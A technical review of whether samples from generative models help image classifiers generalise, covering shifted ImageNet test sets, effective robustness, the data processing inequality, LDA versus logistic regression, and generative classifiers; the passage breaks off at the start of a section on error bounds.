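# Can Samples from a Generative Model Help a Supervised Learner Generalise to Unseen Cases?

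## The question, its terms and how a gain is measured

In generative data augmentation, developers use one machine learning model to produce artificial examples and add them to the training set of another. Most research on it concerns image classification, which means assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Labelled photographs are slow and expensive to collect, and privacy or licensing rules make many of them unavailable, especially in medicine. A trained image generator can produce as many pictures as computing time allows. Researchers disagree about how much these pictures help a classifier, and published results conflict.

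A classifier trained on photographs of dogs and other objects may fail to recognise many pencil sketches of dogs because it relied partly on colour and fur texture, which sketches lack. Would it recognise more of them if it were retrained from scratch on the photographs plus a few hundred thousand generated pictures? Would longer training on the same photographs, or adding a batch of real drawings, help as much? A similar question arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and a *world model*, a learned model of its environment, can generate extra experience for it.

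### Classifiers and generators

A *supervised learner* is a model that trains on inputs paired with correct labels and then predicts the labels of new inputs. If the labels are categories, the model is a *classifier*. During training, an algorithm called an optimiser repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the model's error on them and adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly to reduce that error. Researchers then measure *accuracy*, the share of correct predictions, on a test set kept out of training. The classifier estimates $p(y|x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$.

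A *generative model*, or generator, learns the distribution of its training examples and can then produce new ones. A generator that learns a distribution for each class estimates $p(x|y)$, the probability of an image $x$ given its label $y$. Four families of generator appear in this research.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random noise into images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes the simplest version as a zero-sum game. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ideal game ends when generated and real images follow the same distribution and the discriminator can do no better than give each image a one-half probability of being real, but neural networks do not meet the conditions that guarantee this outcome.

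A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Sampling is fast because it only requires running a random code through the decoder once, but the images tend to be blurry.

To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images step by step and train a network to reverse the process. The model can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many passes. This produces sharp images but takes a lot of computation. Score-based models are closely related and learn which direction of change makes a noisy image more probable.

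Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which a point of noise should move to reach a realistic image along a simple path. Sampling follows that velocity from noise to image, often in fewer steps than diffusion needs.

The choice of model family greatly affects sample quality. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) gave a VAE, a diffusion model, a score-based model and a flow-matching model the same training budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They scored the samples by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated and real images using features extracted by a pretrained network; lower is better. The VAE scored 113.9, and the other three scored 11.0 or lower.

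### How a generated image gets its label

A classifier needs a label for each generated image it trains on, and the labelling method determines what kind of mistake can occur.

The most direct way to get labelled samples is to condition the generator on the class. Developers train it on each image together with its label, and can then request a sample of class 3 and label the result accordingly. Kua and Song did this with all four of their generators. The method needs no description of the class in words, which helps in fields such as microscopy, where a category's name means nothing to outsiders.

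An image from a text-to-image model gets its label from the prompt, but it may not show what the prompt describes. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, put each class name into 80 templates, such as "a photo of a dog", generated images with Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, and labelled them with the class name. Twenty annotators looked at a small sample and judged that 86% of the generated images contained the named object, compared with 96% of real ones. The match is worse for rare categories. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, prompted Stable Diffusion 3 for types of blood cell, including basophils and eosinophils, and got images very different from real microscope images.

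The remaining way is to have the generator produce images without labels and an already trained classifier label them. This works with any generator, but the labelling classifier's mistakes become training data. If it trained on the same photographs as the classifier being improved, the two will probably make similar mistakes. If it trained on a larger dataset, its labels add information from outside those photographs.

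### Where the generator's own knowledge comes from

When interpreting a gain, it matters more whether the generator learned from outside data than which family of generator it is. An *own-data generator* trains only on the classifier's own training set, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the closed-set setting. An *outside-data generator* trains on data that never reach the classifier directly, which they call open-set. Stable Diffusion is the usual example of the second kind, since its developers trained it on a vast collection of captioned web images.

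In the dog example, an own-data generator learns only from the photographs. An outside-data generator may have trained on thousands of dog sketches, and prompting it with 80 templates that include drawings and tattoos can lead it to reproduce them. The sketches in the test set are then new to the classifier, but the system as a whole has already trained on sketches. Kua and Song raise this objection to much of the earlier work, because studies with pretrained generators do not separate the value of generated data from that of knowledge transferred by pretraining.

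In one experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model that works on compressed images. The standard version uses Stable Diffusion's compressor, which would have brought in information from other pictures, so they retrained the compressor from scratch.

For either kind of generator, the *mixing ratio*, written α, is the number of generated examples added per real example. At α = 1, half the training set is generated. Kua and Song used ratios as high as α = 8, where eight of every nine images are generated.

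### What "unseen" can mean

Every test of generalisation uses cases absent from the training set, but some differ from the training data more than others. The most similar are new examples from the same distribution, such as another dog photograph collected in the same way as the training photographs. Ordinary test accuracy measures performance on these. A shifted example belongs to a known class but comes from a systematically different source, as the pencil sketch does. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*.

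Other unseen cases combine familiar features in new ways. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of tortoises and sea turtles. Photographers find turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can score well by looking at the background, but it will then misclassify a tortoise in the water. Tortoises and the sea both appeared in training, but never together. Such cases are particularly interesting for text-to-image generators, which can combine things on request.

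The borders are less firm than the definitions suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to collect fresh examples for ImageNet, the main benchmark in the field, with 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. They went back to the same photo-sharing site, restricted themselves to a similar period and repeated the original labelling procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points all the same. To find out why, they split the difference in error between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts, where $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions behind the two sets and $L$ is the error:

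$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first term measures how far years of tuning had fitted models to the old test set, the second measures the effect of the shift, and the third measures chance variation in which images were sampled. Chance variation was too small to explain the drop in accuracy, because with 10,000 images a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way. Tuning was an unlikely cause, because the newer models had the most opportunity to overfit the old test set but lost less accuracy than the older ones. That left the shift as the explanation. Even a careful attempt to collect the same kind of images had produced slightly harder ones.

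### The shifted ImageNet test sets

Most of the evidence on shifted images comes from four test sets built to accompany ImageNet.

- **ImageNet-Sketch**, by Wang, Ge and colleagues, holds 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
- **ImageNet-R** holds 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes; Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected exactly what ImageNet's annotators had orders to leave out.
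- **ImageNet-V2** is the replication by Recht and colleagues, with 10,000 new photographs.
- **ObjectNet** holds 50,000 photographs that paid volunteers took in their own homes, with background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, found that performance fell by 40 to 45% on it.

A good score on one of these sets does not imply a good score on another. ImageNet-V2 is close to ordinary photographs, while ObjectNet comes nearest to testing new combinations because its images combine familiar things in unusual ways, such as a chair lying on its side on a bed.

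Blurring the original test images or adding noise to them is easier than collecting new ones. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that, across the models in its collection that differed from standard training, robustness to such artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on ImageNet-V2. Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that interventions developed on artificial corruptions fail on real shifts, and some of those interventions did help on ImageNet-R. Both groups still test on naturally occurring images, which is safer.

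### Accuracy gap and effective robustness

The simplest measure of how badly a shift hurts a classifier $f$ is the *accuracy gap*, its accuracy on the shifted test set minus its accuracy on the standard one:

$$AG(f) = acc_{shifted}(f) - acc_{standard}(f)$$

The gap is usually negative, and a value near zero looks like robustness. Ranking classifiers by shifted accuracy alone can mislead, since a classifier may do better on sketches only because it does better on everything. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy falls 14 points under the shift, compared with five for the first.

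Their remedy rests on a regularity. When they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly. They fitted a line through those models and defined *effective robustness* as the height of a classifier above it:

$$\rho(f) = acc_{shifted}(f) - \beta(acc_{standard}(f))$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$ would reach. The relation is linear only on a logit scale, so the baseline is $\beta(x) = expit(w \cdot logit(x) + b)$, where $logit(x) = \ln(x/(1-x))$ is the log odds of a correct answer, expit is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted.

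An accuracy gap can narrow without any improvement, as an invented example shows. Suppose that for ordinary classifiers the odds of a correct answer on sketches are a quarter of the odds on photographs (that is, $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 4$). A classifier that gets 80% of photographs right has odds of 4 to 1, so it should get 50% of sketches right, and it does. Its accuracy gap is −30 points and its effective robustness is zero. Its developers then add many poor generated pictures to its training data and retrain it. Accuracy on photographs drops to 65%, while accuracy on sketches stays at 50%. The gap has halved to −15 points only because the classifier now gets more photographs wrong.

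Effective robustness does not reveal the problem either. An ordinary classifier with 65% accuracy on photographs would reach about 32% on sketches, so the retrained one has an effective robustness of 18 points. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, the shifted accuracy after an intervention minus the shifted accuracy before it, which is zero in this example. They call an intervention useful only if both quantities are positive.

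This pattern occurs in practice. When Bansal and Grover trained a ResNeXt-50 classifier on 1.3 million real ImageNet photographs, it scored 78.4% on ImageNet and 25.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Trained on the same number of Stable Diffusion images and no real ones, it scored 32.4% and 21.6%. The gap shrank from 53 points to 11, but accuracy fell on both sets. Averaged over five classifiers, training on generated images alone gave an effective robustness of 49.9 points on ObjectNet, where ResNeXt-50 scored only 19.4%. Those numbers are compatible only if the baseline predicted an accuracy below zero. Bansal and Grover describe their baseline as a linear fit to standard classifiers. A straight line can predict negative accuracy when it is extended far below the accuracies of the models it was fitted to, which the logit form cannot do.

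Effective robustness is harder to measure when the generator was trained on outside data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned web images. With ImageNet as the only standard test set, models trained on the web collection LAION showed an average effective robustness of about 6 points. When Shi and colleagues instead predicted shifted accuracy from two standard test sets, one matching each source of training data, the advantage fell to zero. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's output is in a similar position because its training data also come from two sources. Bansal and Grover controlled only for ImageNet accuracy, so their effective-robustness figures probably overstate the benefit of the generated images. This criticism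 does not apply to their gains in plain shifted accuracy, which do not depend on a baseline.

Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet down by factors of up to 32 and found that accuracy fell while effective robustness stayed the same. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that the size of a training set does not affect effective robustness if the distribution stays the same. An own-data generator that imitated its training photographs perfectly would supply more of the same distribution, so one would expect it to raise a classifier's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

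### What a fair test has to hold constant

A higher score after adding generated images does not by itself show that the images caused the gain, and much of the disagreement in the literature results from differences in what experimenters compared.

The classifiers being compared must be trained on the same real data, and so must the generator if it is meant to use no other data. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how generated images help when only a tenth of the photographs are available, but takes the images from a generator trained on all of them. Information from the other nine tenths then reaches the classifier through the generated images. Kua and Song avoid this by training a new generator for each training-set size, as do Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

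They also need the same number of optimiser steps. Researchers usually train for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training set, so a larger set means more steps. With 50,000 real images and batches of 128, an epoch takes about 390 steps; at α = 8 it takes about 3,500. The augmented classifier then gets nine times as many steps, and some of its advantage may come from the extra training alone. Bansal and Grover trained their ImageNet classifiers for 40 epochs, so the one trained on real and generated images together took twice as many steps as the one trained on real images only.

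*Conventional augmentation*, which alters real images by fixed rules such as cropping, flipping or recolouring, takes very little compute, so generated data should have to beat it. Kua and Song compared each mixture containing generated images with a baseline that had the same number of transformed real images instead. Both used the same training recipe, so the number of training steps was also equal. The baseline achieved most of the largest gains that the generators produced. They also cite earlier GAN experiments on CIFAR-10 by Zheng and colleagues, in which generated images could raise accuracy for a classifier trained without standard augmentation but lower it for one trained with it. A study that leaves out this baseline can therefore report a gain that would disappear with the augmentation ordinarily used in training.

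Training depends on chance, through the initial weights and the order of the examples, so a single run proves little. Experimenters repeat each run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine these choices, and report the spread of results. Bansal and Grover found standard deviations of 0.2 to 1 point over three seeds, which makes their gain of about one point on ObjectNet hard to tell from noise, though not their gains of about 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Kua and Song also used three seeds, but trained each generator only once per dataset and training-set size. Their error bars therefore include variation from training the classifier and choosing the samples, but not from training the generator.

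## Whether samples can contain anything the training data did not

A fair test can show whether generated images helped. For an own-data generator, information theory seems to settle the matter before anyone runs the test, by the following argument:

1. An own-data generator is the result of a computation on its training set, plus random noise.
2. No computation on a dataset can add information about the world the dataset came from, so the generator's samples carry no more of it than the training set did.
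3. A learner improves only if it receives more information.
4. Adding the samples to the training set therefore cannot improve the classifier.

The claim about computation is a theorem. The description of the generator is false for generators trained on outside data, and slightly false even for those trained on the learner's own data. The claim about learners is false in general, and is the most interesting of the three.

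### The data processing inequality

The theorem is the *data processing inequality*. It uses *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$ on average and is zero when the two are unrelated. Let $W$ be what the classifier has to learn about, such as the true distribution of labelled photographs. Let $D$ be the training set drawn from it, and $S$ the samples from a generator trained on $D$. Because $S$ depends on $W$ only through $D$,

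$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

The proof is short. The information that $D$ and $S$ together give about $W$ splits in two ways:

$$I(W;D,S) = I(W;D) + I(W;S|D) = I(W;S) + I(W;D|S)$$

The term $I(W;S|D)$ is the information about the world that the samples add to the training set. It is zero, because once $D$ is fixed the samples vary only with the generator's random noise. The inequality follows because $I(W;D|S)$ cannot be negative. By the same equation, when a classifier trains on real and generated images together, the combined set holds exactly as much information about the world as the real images alone.

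Drawing more samples does not change this. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness inside the pipeline can change how training proceeds but adds no information unless it is correlated with the world. The bound also applies to a world model trained only on an agent's stored experience.

### Knowledge that enters from elsewhere

When a generator was trained on outside data, the inequality holds with that data in place of $D$. Samples from Stable Diffusion, for example, are limited by the web images it was trained on, so they can contain information that the classifier's photographs lack. This raises the question of whether retrieving some of those real images would help the classifier as much as generating samples.

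Even an own-data pipeline usually draws on knowledge that is not in its data. In conventional augmentation, for example, a mirrored photograph of a dog is computed from the original, but the person who adds it to the training set also knows that a mirrored dog is still a dog, which the photographs alone do not establish. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) argues that synthetic data cannot boost sample size for statistical inference, but it accepts uses of this kind if prior knowledge of the task justifies the method. One of its examples is a transformation that stops an image classifier from tying "sky" and "ocean" to their height in the picture.

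A generator's design contains assumptions too, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to be related. Where such an assumption is true, it supplies something the dataset lacked. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* concludes that synthetic data can be effective only if the pipeline contains some outside signal correlated with the world, such as a verifier, an environment or a fixed reference. This criterion is compatible with everything below if a true assumption counts as a fixed reference; otherwise, the Gaussian example below is a counterexample.

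### Gains without new information

The data processing inequality limits what the best possible learner could extract from a dataset. Actual learners fall short of that limit, so a different computation on the same data can still produce a better classifier.

Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, applied the inequality to a problem in chemistry and also ran an experiment. They wanted to estimate the statistics of a fluctuating energy difference between two electronic states of a molecule, a task that normally requires long, compute-intensive simulation. They trained a diffusion model on one simulated run of 0.1 nanoseconds, generated many further runs, and compared the resulting statistics with those from a reference 100 times as long. The estimates from the generated runs were several times closer to the reference than those from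 the training run.

The improvement stopped after about 4 nanoseconds of generated data, while the error from real simulation kept falling. At that point, the generator's output was as accurate as 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation, or 2.5 to 5 times the data it had trained on. That range comes from four generators trained on the same simulation run with different random seeds, so it doesn't include the variation from training on a different run.

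To explain the plateau, Huang and colleagues split the expected squared error of an estimate $\hat\theta$ of a true value $\theta_0$, computed from samples of a generator $Q$, into three parts:

$$E[(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^2] = E_Q[Var(\hat\theta|Q)] + Var_Q[E(\hat\theta|Q)] + (E[\hat\theta] - \theta_0)^2$$

The expected squared error of an estimate made from generated samples has three parts. The first comes from chance variation in which samples the generator produced, and it shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. The second is the *variance* from the generator itself, which would have turned out differently with another training set or seed. The third is the square of the *bias*, the amount by which the estimate is wrong on average. More samples don't reduce the last two parts, so the error levels off.

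The plateau can lie below the error of the real data only if the generator is biased. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, every unbiased estimate from $N$ real examples has a variance of at least $1/(N \cdot I_P)$, where $I_P$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how much information one example provides about $\theta_0$. Generating more samples doesn't change that limit. But a generator that smooths its data adds a little bias and reduces variance by more. It acts as a *regulariser*, something that keeps a learner from fitting chance features of its training set. A generator that only redrew its training examples at random would not smooth them, so its plateau would equal the error of the real data.

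Even a strong classifier may benefit from such help. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) studies classifiers that reach the best possible accuracy as their training sets grow without limit. It proves, in the classification setting it analyses, that for any finite number of training examples some processing step before classification improves the result. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular generator provides such a step. Kua and Song trained four classifier architectures on six datasets with own-data samples and found that accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

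### A Gaussian generator for a logistic classifier

A small example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs by a single measurement. The five cats in the training set measure 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the five dogs measure 9, 12, 12, 13 and 14.

*Logistic regression* models the log odds of a label as a weighted sum of the features. When a threshold separates the classes perfectly and the weights are not regularised, training moves the threshold to the midpoint between the closest examples from opposite classes. Here those examples are 6 and 9, so the threshold is 7.5. The other eight animals do not affect it.

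We can fit a generator to the same ten numbers, with one Gaussian, or bell curve, for the cats and one for the dogs. The curves share a width and are centred on the class averages, 4 and 12. We then train logistic regression on millions of labelled samples from each curve. The curves overlap, and the threshold settles where they cross, at 8. It now depends on all ten animals. If the smallest dog had measured 8 instead of 9, the threshold from the real data would have moved by 0.5 and the threshold from the generated data by only 0.1. The samples add no information, but if cats and dogs really follow bell curves of equal width, the steadier threshold will be better on average.

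The same thing happens with many features. Let $\hat\mu_+$ and $\hat\mu_-$ be the fitted class averages and $\hat\Sigma$ the shared covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. For equally common classes, the log odds of the fitted model are

$$\log\frac{p(x|+)}{p(x|-)} = (\hat\mu_+ - \hat\mu_-)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} x - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat\mu_+^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \hat\mu_+ - \hat\mu_-^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \hat\mu_-\right)$$

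The terms that are quadratic in $x$ cancel because both classes share $\hat\Sigma$, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form logistic regression fits. Given unlimited samples, logistic regression therefore recovers these weights, provided the training set is large enough for $\hat\Sigma$ to have an inverse. This rule is *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), a method from the 1930s that statisticians compute directly from the averages and the covariance. In this example, then, unlimited sampling has the same effect as switching from logistic regression to LDA.

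In 1975, Bradley Efron calculated how much the switch helps when the Gaussian assumption is true. He compared the two methods by *excess risk*, a classifier's error minus the lowest error its model class can reach. For both methods, excess risk shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, so the ratio of the two excess risks measures their relative efficiency in using data. Lee and Wang reproduce his figures for equally common classes in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*. The last column below is one divided by the efficiency.

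| Distance between class centres (standard deviations) | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression relative to LDA | Real examples logistic regression needs for each one LDA needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 |

The samples barely help when the classes overlap strongly. When the classes are three standard deviations apart, unlimited samples help as much as 56% more real data, and at four they help as much as nearly tripling the real data. These figures are limits for large training sets, but LDA also outperformed logistic regression in Lee and Wang's simulations with 50 to 1,000 examples.

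### When the generator's assumption is false

Every gain in that table depends on the data being Gaussian. Lee and Wang also tested a version of LDA with a stronger assumption, that the features are independent within each class. They used 100 features and only 100 training examples, and kept the lowest possible error at 15.9% throughout. When the features were independent, this method's error was 8.5 percentage points above the minimum, compared with 15.7 for logistic regression. When the features had a correlation of 0.1, the method still had the lower error, at 12.1 points above the minimum to 15.5. Its error was higher than logistic regression's at a correlation of 0.3, by 19.8 points to 14.5, and at 0.5, by 24.5 to 13.4. A classifier trained on samples from a generator with the same false assumption would have the same extra error, however many samples the generator produced.

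A variant with a weaker assumption, which blended independence with the correlations observed in the data, did much better, staying between 8.5 and 9.6 points at every level of correlation. Some false assumptions do little harm. When Lee and Wang gave one class a wider spread than the other, which violates LDA's assumption of a shared covariance, LDA was still among the more robust of the linear methods they compared.

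The amount of data also matters. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression with *naive Bayes*, a generative method that models each feature separately within each class. Naive Bayes can get close to its final error after a number of examples proportional to $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to $d$. Each quantity that naive Bayes estimates is an average, and the chance that an average is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so keeping all the estimates accurate takes only a few more examples as features are added. The result requires that a good share of the features carry information about the label and that the features not depend too strongly on each other.

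However, the final error of naive Bayes is at least as high as that of logistic regression. Both methods produce linear rules, but logistic regression converges to the best one available, while naive Bayes converges to the one its independence assumption implies. Ng and Jordan therefore expected naive Bayes to do better on small training sets and logistic regression to overtake it on larger ones. They found this pattern on most of 15 standard datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, where logistic regression probably never had enough examples to catch up.

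They criticised Efron's comparison because it assumed that the Gaussian model was true, which rules out a crossover. Their result also applies to samples, by the same reasoning as before. Logistic regression trained on unlimited samples from a naive Bayes generator learns the naive Bayes rule, so replacing the real data with samples would help when real examples are scarce and hurt once they are plentiful.

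### Samples that a classifier has to label

In the Gaussian example, the generator learned each class separately, so the labels shaped the samples. An unconditional generator learns only $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, and an already trained classifier, the teacher, labels its samples. If the teacher trained on the same labelled set, a student model can learn from the samples only where inputs tend to lie and what the teacher predicts there.

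In *What If I Don't Have In-Domain Unlabeled Data for Semi-Supervised Learning?*, He, Nassar and colleagues (2021) tested this on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with a method they called Generative Self-Training. For each task, they trained the text generator GPT-2 further on the inputs, without the labels, and used it to produce 40 times as many examples as the task had. A teacher model, RoBERTa trained on the labelled data, labelled the generated examples. A student model then trained on real and generated examples in equal parts and became the teacher for the next round. The average score rose from 86.2 to 87.2 after one round and 87.4 after two, and did not improve after a third.

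Asking the generator directly for labelled examples lowered the score. On RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the score was 78.8 without generated data, 81.4 with teacher-labelled samples and 74.4 with samples from a class-conditional version of GPT-2. He and colleagues found the same order on the three other tasks they tested. A likely reason is that generated text often doesn't match the requested label, while a teacher labels the text that was actually generated. Using the teacher's full probabilities also helped, as using only its top choice gave a score of 80.7 on RTE.

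In another of their experiments, a 12-layer teacher averaged 82.6 on GLUE, and a 6-layer student trained on the original data averaged 79.8. Adding teacher-labelled samples raised the student's average to 82.5. The samples gave the student more inputs on which to copy the teacher. None of these experiments tests a closed loop, though, because GPT-2 and RoBERTa had both been trained on large collections of outside text.

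When could unlabelled samples improve a classifier beyond what its labels allow? The usual condition is the *cluster assumption*, that each class forms a clump, so that a good decision boundary runs through sparsely populated regions. Unlabelled data can show where those regions are. Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, analysed this when the unlabelled data come from a slightly different distribution, as a generator's samples would. Their method adds a penalty that pushes the boundary away from crowded areas. For two Gaussian classes with $d$ features, $m$ labelled examples and $n$ unlabelled ones, they proved a better error bound than for training on the labelled data alone if

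$$shift \le O(d/m) \quad \text{and} \quad n \ge \Omega(m^2/d)$$

The shift here is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance examples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. $O$ and $\Omega$ hide constant factors. The conditions are therefore harder to meet with more labelled data, because the unlabelled data must be closer to the true distribution and there must be more of it.

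In a simulation with 200 features, training on 10 labelled examples gave 59% accuracy. Adding 10,000 unlabelled examples raised accuracy to 82% when they came from the same distribution and to 81% when they came from a shifted one, close to the 83% that 10,000 labelled examples gave. On images of human tissue, with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, adding 3,000 unlabelled images from a different dataset to 50 labelled images raised accuracy from 82% to 87%.

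In all of these experiments, the unlabelled examples were fresh draws from a real or simulated source, so they added new information. Samples from an own-data generator add none, and the generator's errors are probably too large to meet the theorem's condition. A Gaussian average estimated from $m$ examples is typically off by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$, which exceeds $d/m$ when there are more examples than features. When there are fewer examples than features, the standard bound for labelled data gives no guarantee that the theorem could improve on. An outside-data generator trained on plenty of similar inputs could plausibly meet the condition.

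### Combinations absent from the training set

A generator can go beyond its training data by producing a picture unlike any it trained on. For cases like the tortoise in the water, it also matters whether the generator combines familiar features in new ways.

*Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018) tests this with images of two handwritten digits, which allow a hundred ordered pairs. Generators trained on about 10 of the pairs produced few new ones, while those trained on about 80 produced almost all the pairs. The number of parameters and the size of the training set made little difference. Limited capacity did not explain the result, because a network trained with labels to recognise which pairs had appeared did so perfectly. The experiments used GANs, VAEs and similar models, before diffusion models became standard.

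Generators also produced values of single features that were absent from their training data. After training on pictures that all contained the same number of dots, they often produced pictures with a different number. After training on images that were either 40% or 50% red, they produced many that were about 45% red.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. An image with a new pair of digits is a guess based on the assumption that the two digits are nearly independent, and the guess can be right even though the training data did not establish it. A generator also seems least likely to make such guesses where a classifier most needs them. In the tortoise example, the training set contains only two of the four combinations of animal and background. That resembles the case with 10 pairs more than the case with 80, so an own-data generator would probably repeat the two combinations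 it trained on. A text-to-image model is more likely to produce the missing combinations, because tortoises and water each appear in many settings in its outside data.

### Generators used directly as classifiers

If a generator's assumptions are what help, one can also use them without drawing samples. A *generative classifier* learns $p(x|y)$ and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label $y$ with the highest $p(x|y)\,p(y)$. LDA and naive Bayes are simple examples. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) builds modern ones, using a class-conditional diffusion model for images. The method adds noise to the test image, uses the model to remove it once under each possible label, repeats this with different noise, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error.

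They were interested in *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general, such as the background behind a bird. They trained the generative classifiers and ordinary ones from scratch and compared them. The table gives accuracy in percent. Accuracy under shift means accuracy either on data from a new source or on the group for which the classifier does worst, depending on the benchmark.

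| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier, no shift | Generative classifier, no shift | Ordinary classifier, under shift | Generative classifier, under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type, with background as the shortcut) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair, with gender as the shortcut) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
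| FMoW (satellite images, by region and year) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did better under shift on all five datasets. The margin on CelebA is misleading, since an ordinary classifier with rebalanced training data reached 68.9%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8 points under shift but lost nearly 11 points on ordinary test data.

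Li and colleagues attribute the gains to what each kind of training rewards. An ordinary classifier that has found the shortcut already gets most training examples right, so its error on them fades, along with the pressure to learn anything else. On CivilComments, they found that the size of the training signal from these examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but did not fade in the generative one. The generative classifier models $p(x|y)$, so it has to account for the whole input, including the features that really define the class.

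They also tested whether modelling the inputs without conditioning on the label would be enough. On CivilComments they trained a text model to predict both the comment and the label that followed it, which adds a model of $p(x)$ to ordinary classification. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for ordinary classification and 61.4% for the generative classifier. The generative classifier's benefit came from modelling the inputs separately for each label, which an unconditional generator does not do.

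In a simplified version with Gaussian data, Li and colleagues gave each example one reliable feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. When they made the reliable feature noisier, raising its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression both with and without the shift. The method favours whichever features predict the label most consistently, which helps only when those are the right features.

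These results are strong evidence that a learner can improve without more information, even on shifted data. The training sets already contained enough information to do much better under shift, but ordinary training failed to use it. However, Li and colleagues drew no samples, and a classifier trained on samples need not inherit the advantage. Given unlimited labelled samples, a flexible enough classifier should approach the generator's own rule where the samples fall, but shifted test images may fall elsewhere. A generator that reproduces Waterbirds faithfully will also place most of its water birds in front of water, so a classifier trained on its output in the ordinary way can learn the same shortcut again. The generative classifier avoids this by running the generator on every test image, once per label for each draw of noise, which Li and colleagues consider too much computation for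 practical use.

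## How errors in generated samples limit the gain

A generator can help a classifier when the generator's built-in assumptions are true, but a classifier trained on its samples also learns from its mistakes. In *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, Zheng, Wu and Li (2023) proved an error bound for classifiers trained on real and generated data together, and in November 2026 Kua and Song extended it to excess risk. The bound helps show what the gain depends on, but it is much too pessimistic to predict how large the gain will be.

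### What the mismatch can cost

Let $P$ be the distribution of real labelled images and $G$ the distribution of the generator's samples. At mixing ratio α, the classifier trains on draws from the mixture

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}P + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}G$$

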